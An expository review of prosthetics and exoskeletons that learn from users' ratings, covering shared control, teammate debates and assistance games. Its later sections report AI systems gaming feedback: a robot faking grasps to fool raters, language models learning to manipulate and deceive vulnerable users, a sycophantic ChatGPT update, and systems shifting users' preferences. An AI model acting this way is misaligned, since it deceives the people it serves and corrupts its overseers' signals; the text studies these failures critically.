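An error response shows that something went wrong, but not what the person wanted instead. If there were only two options, the learner can infer that the other one was right, but if there were four, three possibilities remain. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe studies with three or four possible commands, where researchers dealt with this by retraining the decoder only on commands that had produced no error response.

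Users already reveal many of their judgements by undoing a device's actions. If a prosthetic hand closes and the user immediately opens it again, the hand probably closed at the wrong moment or with the wrong grip. Giving this feedback takes no extra effort, because the user would have corrected the mistake anyway.

Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *X2T*, a typing interface for people who can't use a keyboard. The interface guesses the intended word from an input such as a webcam image of the user's eyes, and the user presses backspace if the guess is wrong. A model learns to predict which guesses will lead to a backspace, and the interface then makes fewer such guesses. In a test with 12 people who typed by looking at words, it eventually outperformed an interface that did not learn.

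Moving a robot arm is harder, because one mistaken guess can affect a long series of motor commands. In *ASHA* (2022), Chen, Gao and colleagues first trained a policy offline to carry out useful movements, so the interface only had to learn which movement a user's gaze indicated. Users reported whether each attempt had succeeded. When a success followed a failure, the system used the success to infer what the user had meant the first time. Crowder and colleagues' simulated arm also learned from its misses, but Chen and colleagues' method recovers the user's actual goal. The 12 participants trained the interface in less than ten minutes to perform tasks such as flipping a light switch with a simulated arm.

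A correction can be more informative than a bad rating. If the user opens the hand and then selects a pinch grip, the controller can learn to use that grip next time. However, a user can't undo a spill, and may not bother to correct a slightly jerky movement. A controller trained only on corrections would count those movements as successes. Users also undo actions because they have changed their minds or given the wrong command, so a correction doesn't always mean the controller made an error.

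A system can combine a brain signal with a correction from the user. The 2026 review describes a system in which a robot chooses a target for drilling. If the system detects an error response in the person's brain signal, the robot stops quickly, and the person shows it the right target with a hand gesture.

Most research with error responses has focused on correcting the current mistake. The review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) found fewer studies that used them to prevent future mistakes.

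### When user and controller both adapt

People adjust to a device as they use it. If a prosthetic wrist always turns too little, its user learns to tense the muscle harder. If the controller is learning too, it and the user may both correct the same error.

A simple model shows what can go wrong. Suppose a wrist stops 10 degrees short of its target. On the next attempt, the user corrects a fraction a of the error and the controller corrects a fraction b, so the new error is:

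e′ = (1 − a − b)e

If both correct the whole error (a = b = 1), the wrist turns 20 degrees further and overshoots by 10. Both then correct the overshoot, and the wrist falls 10 degrees short again. The wrist keeps alternating for as long as both correct this way, although either could have corrected the error alone.

The alternation stops if the controller learns more slowly. If b is 0.2, the error shrinks from 10 degrees to an overshoot of 2, then to a shortfall of 0.4, and soon disappears. But in total the user has added 8.3 degrees of correction and the controller only 1.7. Since the wrist now reaches its target, neither an automated reward for accuracy nor a satisfied user's ratings would lead the controller to take over the rest. The user may go on tensing harder than necessary for years. A reward that also counted the user's muscle effort would reveal the problem, but designers would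 have to choose another weight.

Another remedy is for the user and controller to take turns. In *Fine-tuning Myoelectric Control through Reinforcement Learning in a Game Environment*, 15 able-bodied people played a music game by moving their fingers, and a controller inferred the movements from muscle signals in the forearm. The researchers retrained the controller only between songs, which lasted 137 seconds each, so that it wouldn't change while people were playing and training wouldn't cause delays. The game showed players which movement to make, so the reward could be based on whether the controller inferred that movement.

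Turn-taking also made it possible to separate the controller's learning from the participants'. After eight rounds of retraining, participants played the song once more with the original controller. The table gives their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Round | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original controller, at the start | 0.29 |
| Retrained controller, after eight rounds | 0.78 |
| Original controller, at the end | 0.35 |

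Practice with the game raised the score on the original controller by only about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from retraining. This figure may understate what the players learned, because by the end they had spent eight rounds using other versions of the controller, and some of their new habits may not have suited the original one. In a separate test without the game, the retrained controller identified the exact movement 60% of the time and the original one 43%. The retrained controller did not help one of the 15 players.

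Daily life has no regular breaks like those between songs, but a prosthesis could collect data during the day and update overnight. The user would then have a stable device to practise with and judge. A bad update would last until the next one, unless the user could return to the previous version.

### Tuning a knee while its wearer changes their walk

In *Human-prosthesis cooperation* (2022), Fylstra, Lee and colleagues deliberately had the wearer and the prosthesis adapt at the same time. Their reinforcement learning algorithm tuned a motorised prosthetic knee while its wearer walked on a treadmill. Every four strides, the algorithm adjusted the 12 numbers that set the knee's stiffness, damping and resting angle in each of four phases of a step. It continued until the knee moved much as knees typically do in people without an amputation.

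In earlier work, the group had found that the knee's movements reached their target size more easily than their target timing, because the walker decides when the foot lands and leaves the ground. They therefore gave the walker a timing goal as well. A screen showed how long the prosthetic foot stayed on the ground at each step, averaged over four steps, next to a target time. The reward was automated and nobody rated the prosthesis, but the study is relevant to human judgement because it measured how much the result depends on the walker rather than the controller.

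Four participants had an amputation at or above the knee. The other seven did not, and wore the prosthesis on an adapter that held their own knee bent. The algorithm tuned the knee three times for each participant, once without the screen, once with a target the participant found comfortable, and once with a longer target. The longer target was usually 0.10 to 0.15 seconds above the comfortable one. People with amputations often spend less time on the prosthetic leg than on the other, so spending longer on it could make their walk more even.

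The comfortable target shortened tuning for people without an amputation but lengthened it for those with one. Three of the four people with amputations needed fewer than five extra rounds of adjustment, if any, while the fourth needed about 20. His margin of balance was also 23% smaller when the knee had been tuned with the screen. The group suspects he struggled to keep to the target time, or that the screen took up attention he needed for walking. Ordinary walking already takes more concentration for people with amputations than for others.

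The evidence for this slowdown is weak. The statistical test appears to have compared the total number of rounds in each group, so the one man could account for most of the difference. Everyone also completed the tuning without the screen first, then the tuning with it on a later day.

Participants kept to their target times about as well while the knee was changing as after it stopped changing. With the longer target, the people with amputations increased their time on the prosthetic leg from 0.96 to 1.06 seconds, and the difference between their legs fell from 24% to 19%. The improvement lasted after the screen was switched off but had mostly disappeared after a ten-minute rest.

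The group had hoped that tuning the knee during this more even walk would help people maintain it, but overall, knees tuned with the screen led to no better timing or symmetry than knees tuned without it. Four of the 11 participants did better on at least one of these measures. Fylstra and colleagues concluded that the combination was feasible but had no clear benefit for tuning or walking. Their study included only four people with amputations and tested one kind of timing goal, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from a different goal or a less distracting signal, such as a vibration.

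Fylstra and colleagues attribute this to the walker's own habits and goals, which can outweigh the settings of the prosthesis. Someone concentrating on balance may use more energy whatever the controller does, so an algorithm designed to reduce energy use may never settle on a setting. They think this could be one reason earlier attempts to tune prostheses for people with amputations often brought little improvement. They suggest inferring the walker's goal from the way they walk, or letting users adjust the prosthesis to fit their existing goal.

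## Tool, partner or teammate

Fylstra and colleagues described a self-tuning knee and the person walking with it as cooperating. Jagodnik and colleagues presented their work on stimulated arms as a step towards human-machine teaming, which their abstract bases on "human user preferences and RL algorithm learning capabilities" (RL is reinforcement learning). The person judges the movements, and the program learns to produce better ones. The two do divide the labour, but so do a home owner and a thermostat that learns from the owner's adjustments, and few people would call the thermostat a teammate.

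### What makes a team

Researchers who study human-machine teams usually ask for more. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, define a team as at least one person and one machine working towards a shared goal. They say interaction becomes teamwork when each side's activities and results depend on the other's, and when the machine acts with some independence and initiative. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, add communication and stress a shared mental model, or a common understanding of the task and each member's role. Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, start from a definition of human teams, in which people have specific roles and adapt to one another as they pursue a goal they all value.

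The table applies these requirements to a stimulated arm whose controller learns from ratings.

| Requirement | Does the controller meet it? |
|---|---|
| Interdependence | Yes. The user can't move the arm without the controller, and the controller gets no ratings without a person. |
| Separate roles | Yes. The user chooses the target and judges the reach, while the controller sets the stimulation. |
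| Mutual adjustment | Only if the judge is also the user. An onlooker's ratings change the controller, but the onlooker has no movements to adapt. |
| Shared goal | In part. The user wants the cup, and the controller learns whatever earns high ratings. |
| Communication | Mostly one way. Ratings go in, and only the movement itself comes out. |
| Initiative | Hardly. The controller tries random variations but never starts a reach. |
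| Shared mental model | No. The critic predicts future reward but doesn't represent what the user is trying to do. |

The shared goal is the most doubtful of these. An arm that hovers beside a cup because this earns good ratings meets its own objective without helping its user. Even if the ratings were perfect, the goal would be entirely the user's. Verhagen and colleagues have a separate category, human-centred AI, for machines such as exoskeletons that extend a person's abilities in pursuit of that person's goals. A controller trained by ratings seems to fit that category better than it fits their definition of a team.

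### Director and assistant

The fullest argument for treating a prosthesis as a partner comes from the research group that trained a simulated arm with approval keys. Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues (2017), in *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents*, call the user the director and the device the assistant. Mathewson, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative capital*, dropped those names in a later version but kept most of the theory. Both papers define agency as the degree to which a system can have, seek and achieve goals, and they list five attributes that a user or a device may have:

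1. It responds in a fixed way, like a conventional myoelectric controller that converts muscle activity into motor speed by an unchanging formula.
2. It adapts over time.
3. It pursues a goal, such as collecting reward.
4. It models the other side as adapting. Users do this when they make their muscle signals especially clear because they know the device is learning from them.
5. It models the other side as pursuing a goal.

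A controller trained by key presses adapts and pursues reward, but it has no model of the person pressing the keys. I-SABL comes closer because it learns a trainer's habits of praise and silence, but it treats those habits as fixed.

According to Pilarski and colleagues, the assistant's simplest goal is to gain the director's approval. The assistant could also have goals of its own, such as keeping its motors from overheating, and the director could override them.

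In the two papers, *capacity* means how well the pair performs on some measure, such as the time needed to finish a task. A new pair performs well below its potential. It improves by building up *communicative capital*, the signals, conventions and expectations that user and device acquire through use. Building it takes effort, just as two people lose time when they stop to define a word but save time whenever they use it again.

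The group imagines a progression that starts with ratings, when approval and disapproval are the only signals with an agreed meaning. The device then learns to predict approval from the user's face or tone of voice, which spares the user many key presses. Once it can do this, the user teaches it simple commands, and later shorthand for whole sequences of actions. Everything beyond the early steps is hypothetical.

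The theory is hard to test as it stands. Pilarski and colleagues ask whether agency can be measured, so their curves relating agency to capacity illustrate an idea rather than predict results. Their claim that a partnership can do more than either side alone is also easy for a prosthesis to satisfy, because an artificial arm achieves nothing by itself. A better test would compare the partnership with the same user wearing a device that doesn't learn.

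### Predicting the next joint

Edwards and colleagues made that comparison in experiments that both papers describe. Many users of a powered arm can control only one joint at a time. To switch joints, they send a signal that steps to the next one in a fixed list. If the list is hand, wrist rotation, wrist bending, elbow, going from the hand to the elbow takes three signals.

In the experiments, a learning system tracked how people used a robot arm and predicted which joint they would want next. In one version, it suggested that joint, so a single signal could be enough to select it. People finished tasks faster and switched less often than with a fixed list of joints. In another version, the arm switched by itself and then gave a cue. Some users began moving the next joint before they heard the cue, which suggests that they had learned to predict the arm's behavior while the system was still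 learning theirs. In parts of the task where the system was right almost every time, people made fewer manual switches and seemed to watch the arm less.

Experienced users benefited more than beginners. People who understood how the learner worked also tended to move in ways that made them easier to predict. These are good examples of communicative capital, since what the user and the learner expected of each other saved effort. However, the arm stood on a desk, so the experiments don't show how people would react if a limb attached to them changed joints unprompted. The group also classes this learner as adaptive, not goal-seeking, so the results support building prostheses that predict their users, but not the stronger claim that a prosthesis should have goals.

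Another experiment suggests that users don't need to think of the device as a partner to benefit. Parker and colleagues had people steer a wearable extra arm around a confined space, as close to the walls as possible without touching them. The participants wore blindfolds and noise-cancelling headphones, so they depended on signals from the device. The device gave either no signal, a signal on contact, or a signal that grew as a learned prediction of contact rose. The predictive signals greatly reduced the current the motors drew when the arm hit a wall. According to Pilarski and colleagues, the participants didn't know whether the device was learning or simply reacting.

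### What a partner demands

Mathewson and colleagues concede that a device with more agency can require more effort from its user, as some people found when they had to steer a robot and rate it at the same time. People often expect a machine to behave the same way every time, and keeping track of one that learns takes extra mental work. If it learns too slowly, they may stop teaching it. User and device can also interfere with each other so much that they perform worse together than their separate abilities would suggest. The group wants better evidence that learning algorithms are safe on robots attached to people, and better ways of aligning the device's goals with the user's.

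Both papers compare the ideal prosthesis to a guide dog. A guide dog must disobey a command that would lead its owner into danger, and trainers reject dogs that are too obedient. A prosthetic hand might similarly stay closed despite a command to open while it holds a pan of boiling water. But a device can override a command without being a partner. A microwave oven, for example, won't run with its door open. A guide dog also comes with an instructor who knows and trains both the dog and its owner, and teaches the owner what to expect. If the comparison holds, a prosthesis that learns needs a clinician in that role, and probably more training time than a conventional one.

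### A limb that needs no negotiation

Many people would presumably want to use an artificial hand as they use their own, without having to negotiate with it. *Embodiment* is the process by which a device becomes part of someone's body image or sense of self. Pilarski and colleagues count it among the measures of how well a person and device are doing as a pair. They note that someone may learn new tasks with a prosthesis quickly but take longer to stop watching it or to feel that it belongs to them.

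This view favours a device that responds the same way every day, so that its user can master it as an athlete masters a piece of equipment. It also gives a reason to worry about help the user didn't command. People wearing Schäfer and colleagues' hip exoskeleton felt much less in control of their walking with assistance than without it, even though they had chosen the settings themselves.

However, natural limbs also do some things automatically. A person's grip tightens by reflex when a glass starts to slip, and people don't experience this as interference. A device can therefore act like a limb and still adjust its force or timing on its own. Users are more likely to feel that the device is interfering when it chooses which movement to make.

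Pilarski and colleagues acknowledge that users may not accept actions they didn't command, but they see a possible answer in research on people whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Researchers showed a snowy scene to the right half of one such patient's brain and only a chicken claw to the left half, which controls speech. With his left hand, which the right half controls, he chose a picture of a shovel. When asked why, he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The group suggests that the same habit of explaining actions after the fact might let people experience a prosthesis's movements as their own.

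This is speculative, because the patient's hand was part of his body and he had lived with it all his life. A user who experiences the device's mistakes as their own also has no reason to give it a bad rating, which would be a drawback for a controller that learns from ratings.

### Dividing up the commands

Engineers more often describe such devices in terms of *shared control*, in which user and machine both determine the movement. In *A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control*, Losey, McDonald and colleagues (2018) break the problem into detecting what the person intends, dividing control between person and machine, and giving the person feedback. In their example of a prosthetic hand, muscle signals set the grip, an automatic controller adjusts the force so that the object doesn't slip, and a device on the remaining part of the arm lets the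 user feel what is happening.

Instead of giving each side a separate job, a controller can blend their commands. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the usual formula:

u_final = (1 − α)u_human + αu_AI

Here u_human and u_AI are the two commands, and α sets the machine's share, from 0 for full human control to 1 for full machine control. If the user's command is to bend an elbow at 40 degrees a second, the machine's command is 20, and α is 0.25, the elbow bends at 35. Some systems raise α when their estimate of what the user wants is more certain, or when the arm gets close to an obstacle.

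Blending can also turn two good commands into a bad one. If the user steers left around a vase at 20 centimetres a second while the machine steers right at the same speed, and α is 0.5, the sideways commands cancel out and the hand hits the vase. The machine has to identify the user's plan before averaging is useful.

Farhadi and colleagues want the person to lead by setting goals and stepping in when necessary, rather than constantly giving low-level commands. This suits a robot arm that fetches a cup for someone in a wheelchair better than it suits a prosthetic hand, which the user normally controls from moment to moment.

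Shared control doesn't imply friendship or equality, and it gives engineers something definite to build. It is also the more active research field. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, reviewed 195 papers published from 2020 to 2024 and found that assistive robotics was the most common application, with 49 papers. But the evidence from users is thin. Forty-one of the papers had fewer than two participants, and the median among the larger studies was 10.

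Shared control is compatible with learning from ratings, because the blending formula doesn't specify what the machine's command should achieve. Designers could use ratings to train the policy that produces u_AI, or to adjust α to suit someone who wants more or less help.

### A reward that only the person knows

The assistance game is a mathematical model of a helper that doesn't know exactly what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Its parts are:

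- a set of states, S, and a set of actions for each player, A_H for the human and A_R for the robot;
- the probability T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) of reaching state s′ when the players take actions a_H and a_R in state s;
- a set Θ of possible values for θ, which describes what the person wants;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive;
- a starting distribution P₀(s, θ) and a discount γ.

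Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and revises them as it observes what the person does. Both players aim to maximise the same discounted total reward, so they share a goal, although the person alone determines it.

In this model, a rating is evidence about θ, not the reward itself, so a robot gains nothing by collecting praise that doesn't reflect what the person wants. The robot also has a reason to ask questions. Pilarski and colleagues' original learner had no such reason, because its spread, σ, measured how much its actions varied, not its uncertainty about the user's wishes.

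Suppose a prosthetic hand can pick up an object with a firm grip or a light one. The right grip is worth 10 points. The hand can vibrate to ask which grip the user wants, and the interruption costs 2 points. If the hand is certain with probability p that the user wants a firm grip, it should act without asking when the expected loss from a mistake is smaller than the cost of the question:

(1 − p)L < 2

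L is the difference in value between the right grip and the wrong one, and it depends heavily on what the hand is picking up.

| Object | Value of the wrong grip | L | Act without asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | −1 | 11 | 82% |
| Cup of cold water | −10 | 20 | 90% |
| Cup of hot coffee | −50 | 60 | 97% |

A hand that is 93% sure should therefore pick up the cold water but ask about the coffee.

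These figures assume that the hand always reads the reply correctly. If noisy muscle signals make it misread one reply in ten, asking about the cold water is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 2 = 6 points. Acting without asking is worth the same when the hand is 80% sure, so the threshold for acting falls from 90% to 80%.

The choice between acting and asking also depends on whether users correct mistakes. At 95% certainty, the expected loss on one cup of cold water is 1 point, so the hand should act. If it has guessed wrong and the user opens the hand again, it learns the answer without having to ask. But if the user would put up with the wrong grip for ten cups, the expected loss is 10 points, and asking once at the start would have lost fewer.

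Greenberg and Marble describe the same trade-off without the mathematics. A machine that constantly asks for help is almost useless, but one that never asks will sometimes do something unacceptable. They add that the person must have enough time to understand the situation and respond. A hand that senses a glass slipping can't wait for a reply, so it has to act on its best guess.

The model assumes that the person knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. These are strong assumptions, because exoskeleton wearers often discovered their preferences only by trying settings, and some wearers' preferences changed with practice. The designer also chooses which values of θ are possible, so the machine cannot learn about a preference outside that set, whatever it asks.

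### Objections to "teammate"

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to modeling work with machines on work with people. In *Human Centered AI* (2021), he dismisses the familiar picture of a human hand shaking a robot hand as archaic. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from a book published the same year, he proposes "supertools" and "tele-bots" for powerful devices under human control. His examples include surgical robots, which automate a good deal, though no one calls them the surgeon's partner. He also notes that people don't call their pacemakers teammates.

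One of his reasons is that a computer can't be morally or legally accountable, and calling it a teammate may blur who is. Another is that designers who copy human teammates may overlook what machines do better. He describes a rescue robot that sent its operators written descriptions of what its camera saw, when a photograph would have given them more information faster. Designers could make the same mistake with a prosthesis by having it announce its plans in speech when a brief vibration would be enough.

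Greenberg and Marble object to treating the human and the machine as equivalent. If a prosthetic hand drops a hot pan, only the user gets burned. They argue that people who trust each other accept this kind of vulnerability, and that their trust rests on the other person's ability, integrity and goodwill. A machine has only ability, which in practice means reliability, so they recommend asking whether people rely on it to the right extent. The distinction matters for a prosthesis because a user who believes that the hand means well may forgive a mistake that it will keep repeating.

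They also suggest that a machine that works 99.9% of the time may be worse for trust than one whose failures people understand, because a rare, unexplained failure can destroy confidence built over a long period. They base this on general research on learning and offer no data from prostheses. Still, a hand that fails once in 1,000 grasps could easily fail every few days, and its user would benefit from knowing which grasps are risky.

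Sarkar (2023) makes a different complaint in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, arguing that talk of collaboration takes credit away from the people whose work makes AI systems possible. When an assistive arm is trained on ratings, the user does some of that work. Each of Jagodnik and colleagues' judges spent about five hours rating reaches. "Partnership" is a flattering name when a disabled user trains the device without pay and may also have bought it.

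Defenders of the word "teammate" reply that a teammate need not resemble a person. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion post by a researcher who works on adding AI to human teams, mentions their usual example of search-and-rescue dogs. The example shows that a teammate doesn't need human intelligence, but it is a weaker answer to Greenberg and Marble, because a dog can be hurt and responds to its handler's mood, while a prosthetic hand has nothing at stake.

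A more practical reply is that the word affects how people behave. Greenberg and Marble describe an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants worked with either a person or an autonomous program, and treated it either as a teammate or as a tool to direct. Those in the teammate condition sent more messages about the task, and sent as many to the program as to the person. But they acknowledged messages and commented on performance only when working with a person. If calling a prosthesis a partner led users to give it more feedback, the word might be worth keeping for that reason alone. But it would be harmful if it also made them overlook faults.

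*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes the term "sidekick" and argues that the debate over "tool" and "teammate" hides what designers need to know. This criticism is partly justified here, because Pilarski and colleagues' assistant, which predicts what the director wants and gives way when overruled, has much in common with Shneiderman's highly automated tool under human control. Pilarski and colleagues disagree with Shneiderman mainly about whether the device should have goals and whether its user should think of it as having them.

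### What the choice would change

For a prosthetic hand, each description suggests a different design.

| Description | Learning during daily use | When the user's signal is unclear | What the user is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body part | Little, so that the hand stays familiar | Make the usual movement | What the hand touches and where it is |
| Shared control | Optional | Reduce the machine's share of the command | How much the machine is contributing |
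| Assistance game | Constant, about what the user wants | Ask, if a mistake would cost more than the question | Which choice the hand is unsure about |
| Director and assistant | Constant, on both sides | Suggest the likeliest action and let the user refuse | What the hand expects to happen next |

A single device could combine several of these roles. It might keep its basic movements fixed, adjust grip force automatically and ask the user a question only before handling something hot.

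Mathewson and colleagues recommend experiments that vary the agency of the user and the device separately, using standard tests of prosthesis use and tracking where users look. They also suggest having a hidden person operate the device, to imitate a partner more capable than any existing software. If users did no better with the hidden operator than with a fixed controller, there would be little reason to expect more from a learning controller.

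Researchers could separate the effect of a prosthetic hand's design from the effect of its description by giving each person one of three hands: one that never changes, one that learns silently, or one that learns and asks questions. Half of each group would hear their hand described as a tool and half as a partner. After several weeks of home use, the researchers would measure speed, effort, how much people watched the hand and whether it felt like their own. They would then introduce a fault and record how long each person took to correct it or give the hand a lower rating. If only the design affected the results, engineers could drop the word "teammate" without losing any benefit. If people who thought of the hand as a partner taught it better but noticed the fault later, calling it a partner would carry a risk that clinicians should know about.

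A final swap would test for communicative capital. Some users would get a hand whose learning about them had been erased, and others would get one that had learned from somebody else. In a similar test, the music-game study returned players to their original controller, and most of their improvement disappeared. If a hand trained with somebody else worked as well as the user's own, the device would have learned mostly what works for users in general and very little about its own user.

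## Benefits and risks of letting users shape the objective

A device that learns from its user's ratings gives that user some control over its objective, whether people call it a tool or a teammate. Researchers claim three main benefits. The device should suit the person better, it should adapt to changes in their body and wishes without a clinic visit, and people should have a say over machines that move their bodies.

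The evidence is strongest for the first benefit. Exoskeleton wearers usually prefer settings they have tuned over random ones, and wearers of the back suit had consistent preferences. But these trials tuned only a few settings of a finished controller. In the simulated arm study, ten people trained whole controllers by rating the arm, but the study did not test whether the controllers suited them personally.

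Pilarski and colleagues wrote in 2011 that most people with amputations could not improve their own controllers outside the clinic. They proposed learning from key presses as a solution, but their simulation could not test it. The closest evidence comes from the spinal stimulation trial, whose participants judged settings at home, but each judgement covered a whole day, which is too coarse to teach a controller individual movements.

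The third benefit is the hardest to measure. One test would compare how much in control people feel with settings they chose and with settings someone else chose. Whatever the result, users live with the discomfort and the falls, which is a reason to consult them even if a clinician's settings work equally well.

### Comfort now, harm later

Users rate how a movement felt, but some harm, such as joint damage from overloading the intact leg, takes years to become noticeable. Giving future ratings more weight would not help, because the learner can't learn from harm that no rating reflects.

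Rehabilitation has a similar problem on a shorter timescale. Suppose a stroke patient rates a motorised arm brace by how easy each reach felt. The patient gives higher ratings when the brace does more of the work, so the controller learns to do most of the reaching. Even though every rating was honest, the patient then gets less of the practice the therapy was meant to provide.

One remedy is assist-as-needed, which Xia and colleagues describe as giving torque only when the movement strays far from the intended one. For example, the brace might give no help for errors of up to 5 degrees and add 0.5 newton-metres for each degree beyond that, so an error of 9 degrees would bring 2 newton-metres. The patient's ratings could adjust how smoothly the help builds up, but a therapist would set the 5-degree allowance and the learning algorithm could not reduce it.

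When designers can measure a harm, they can either subtract it from the reward or set a limit on it. An invented example with three prosthesis settings shows that the choice matters.

| Setting | Average rating | Extra load on the other leg |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 18% |
| B | 2 | 4% |
| C | 1 | 0% |

If the reward loses 0.05 points for each 1% of extra load, A scores 2.1, B scores 1.8 and C scores 1, so the learner chooses A. If the penalty is doubled, B scores 1.6 and A scores 1.2, so the learner chooses B. But if the wearer rated A 4, its score would rise to 2.2 and the learner would choose A again. A large enough rating can outweigh any fixed penalty. If the rule is to choose the best-rated setting with no more than 5% extra load, the learner chooses B however highly the wearer rates A.

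Such a limit only works for harms that someone has thought of and can measure. A prosthesis has no sensor on the other leg, so the clinic would have to measure the load on that leg at check-ups or put a sensor in that shoe.

### Behaviour that only looks good

People can also misjudge what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from people's comparisons of video clips. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters' choices rewarded that appearance. This can happen even if people give no credit for partial progress, unlike the loops of praise that keep an arm hovering beside a cup.

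The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth. The same remedy applies to assistive devices, where raters need information that lets them distinguish real success from apparent success.

Someone wearing a prosthetic hand is harder to fool than someone watching a video, because a cup that the hand hasn't gripped stays on the table when the arm lifts. But if the user presses the approval key as soon as the fingers close, the controller gets the reward before the lift. Other faults may never become obvious. A hand that squeezes twice as hard as necessary looks secure until it crushes something fragile, such as a paper cup. A person who can't feel their stimulated arm also has to judge it largely by sight, much like the raters in the grasping experiment.

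Designers could therefore ask for the rating after the lift, and use vibration to show how hard the hand is gripping. They could also keep one measurement out of the reward as an independent check, such as a clinic's count of how many objects the user drops in 100 grasps. If the ratings and the number of drops both rise over several months, the controller has probably learned something that pleases the user without improving the grip.

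The check has to cover each user separately. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on simulated users' feedback, and the models reliably learned to get approval through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

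A prosthesis can't persuade users to approve of it, but if a manufacturer trained a single controller on thousands of people's ratings, the controller could still learn to behave differently for different users, because their muscle signals differ. Users who approve of almost everything would rate a poor grip as highly as a good one, so their prostheses could come to grip worse. If there were only a few such users, the average number of drops across all users might hardly change.

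### User approval as a reward for ChatGPT

The best-known case of user approval failing as a reward involves a chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

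OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the user ratings.

The warning signs were weak. The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because of the users' positive response. It finished the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI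 admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Two risks in this case also apply to worn devices. Designers who combine ratings with other rewards have to choose how much weight to give the ratings, and too much makes the other rewards negligible. Short-term approval can also be misleading, since a strong push from an exoskeleton may feel exciting for five minutes but tiring after an hour.

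Flattery itself is a problem for chatbots but not for prosthetic hands, because a hand acts on objects and its user can see a spill. Someone who asks a chatbot for personal advice may not find out for months that the advice was bad.

The wearer is worse off when it comes to detecting problems. OpenAI had expert testers and feedback from a huge number of users, and it still needed two days to recognise the problem. A controller that adapts to one person may have only that person's ratings and an occasional clinic visit, so a slow decline could continue for much longer. Restoring an earlier controller should be quick, but the wearer may already have fallen by then.

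### When the device changes what its user wants

So far, the user's wishes have stayed the same while the ratings failed to express them. A device can also change the wishes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. They write θ for everything about a person that affects their judgement, such as their preferences, beliefs and mood. An action a then influences both the next situation and the next θ, with probability:

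T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A learner rewarded by ratings as the person gives them maximises the sum of R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's state of mind at each moment. It can increase this sum by doing what the person wants now, or by changing what they want to something easier to satisfy.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first one and gives it −100, but it turns him into a believer who gives each later one +100. Showing him nothing scores 0. Both options total 0 over two steps, but from three steps onwards the system scores higher by converting him.

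An exoskeleton could present the same choice. Suppose the wearer rates a moderate push +1 every day. They rate a strong push −1 a day for the first five days, while their muscles and habits adjust, and +2 a day after that. Over H days, the moderate push totals H points and the strong push totals 2H − 15, so the strong push has the higher total after day 15. By then the wearer may be content with the strong push, although they would have refused it on the first day.

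Something like this may already happen without the designer intending it. First-time users of the ankle exoskeleton wanted more assistance as they gained experience. They may have become more skilled and confident or come to rely on the help, and their ratings would look the same in both cases.

The arm controllers described earlier discount the future so steeply that they can't plan even a second ahead, let alone 15 days. But Carroll and colleagues show that short-sightedness doesn't guarantee protection. In their example, a website's misleading headlines attract clicks at once but destroy readers' trust later, so only a far-sighted system would learn to avoid them. A short-sighted exoskeleton could likewise change its wearer gradually. If the wearer always likes a push 5% stronger than the one they are used to, and the controller makes that change every week, the push nearly doubles in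 14 weeks even though the controller never plans ahead.

A designer could also fit a reward model to the wearer's early ratings and never update it, so that the controller gains nothing by changing later ratings. But then an experienced wearer would be stuck with the cautious settings of a beginner. Carroll and colleagues also show that a system serving an early goal can change the person. In their example, Derek wants to be a poet, so the system encourages him to become one, and he then hates it. Collecting new ratings periodically may not solve this either, because a person who has changed may endorse the change.

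The group compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. Under the strictest, a policy is acceptable only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, in every state of mind they could be in. Bob's system fails this test, and the strong push might too. In several of the group's examples, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. For a stimulated arm, doing nothing would mean leaving it limp, so a standard setting would be a more sensible baseline.

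This work consists of theory and small invented examples, so it can't show how often wearable devices will change what their users want. It does suggest that every few months, the wearer could go back to their original setting for long enough to get used to it again, then compare it with the current one. The clinic could also measure how well the wearer walks without the device. If that has got worse, the wearer may want more help because they have lost strength.

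### Trial and error on a body that can fall

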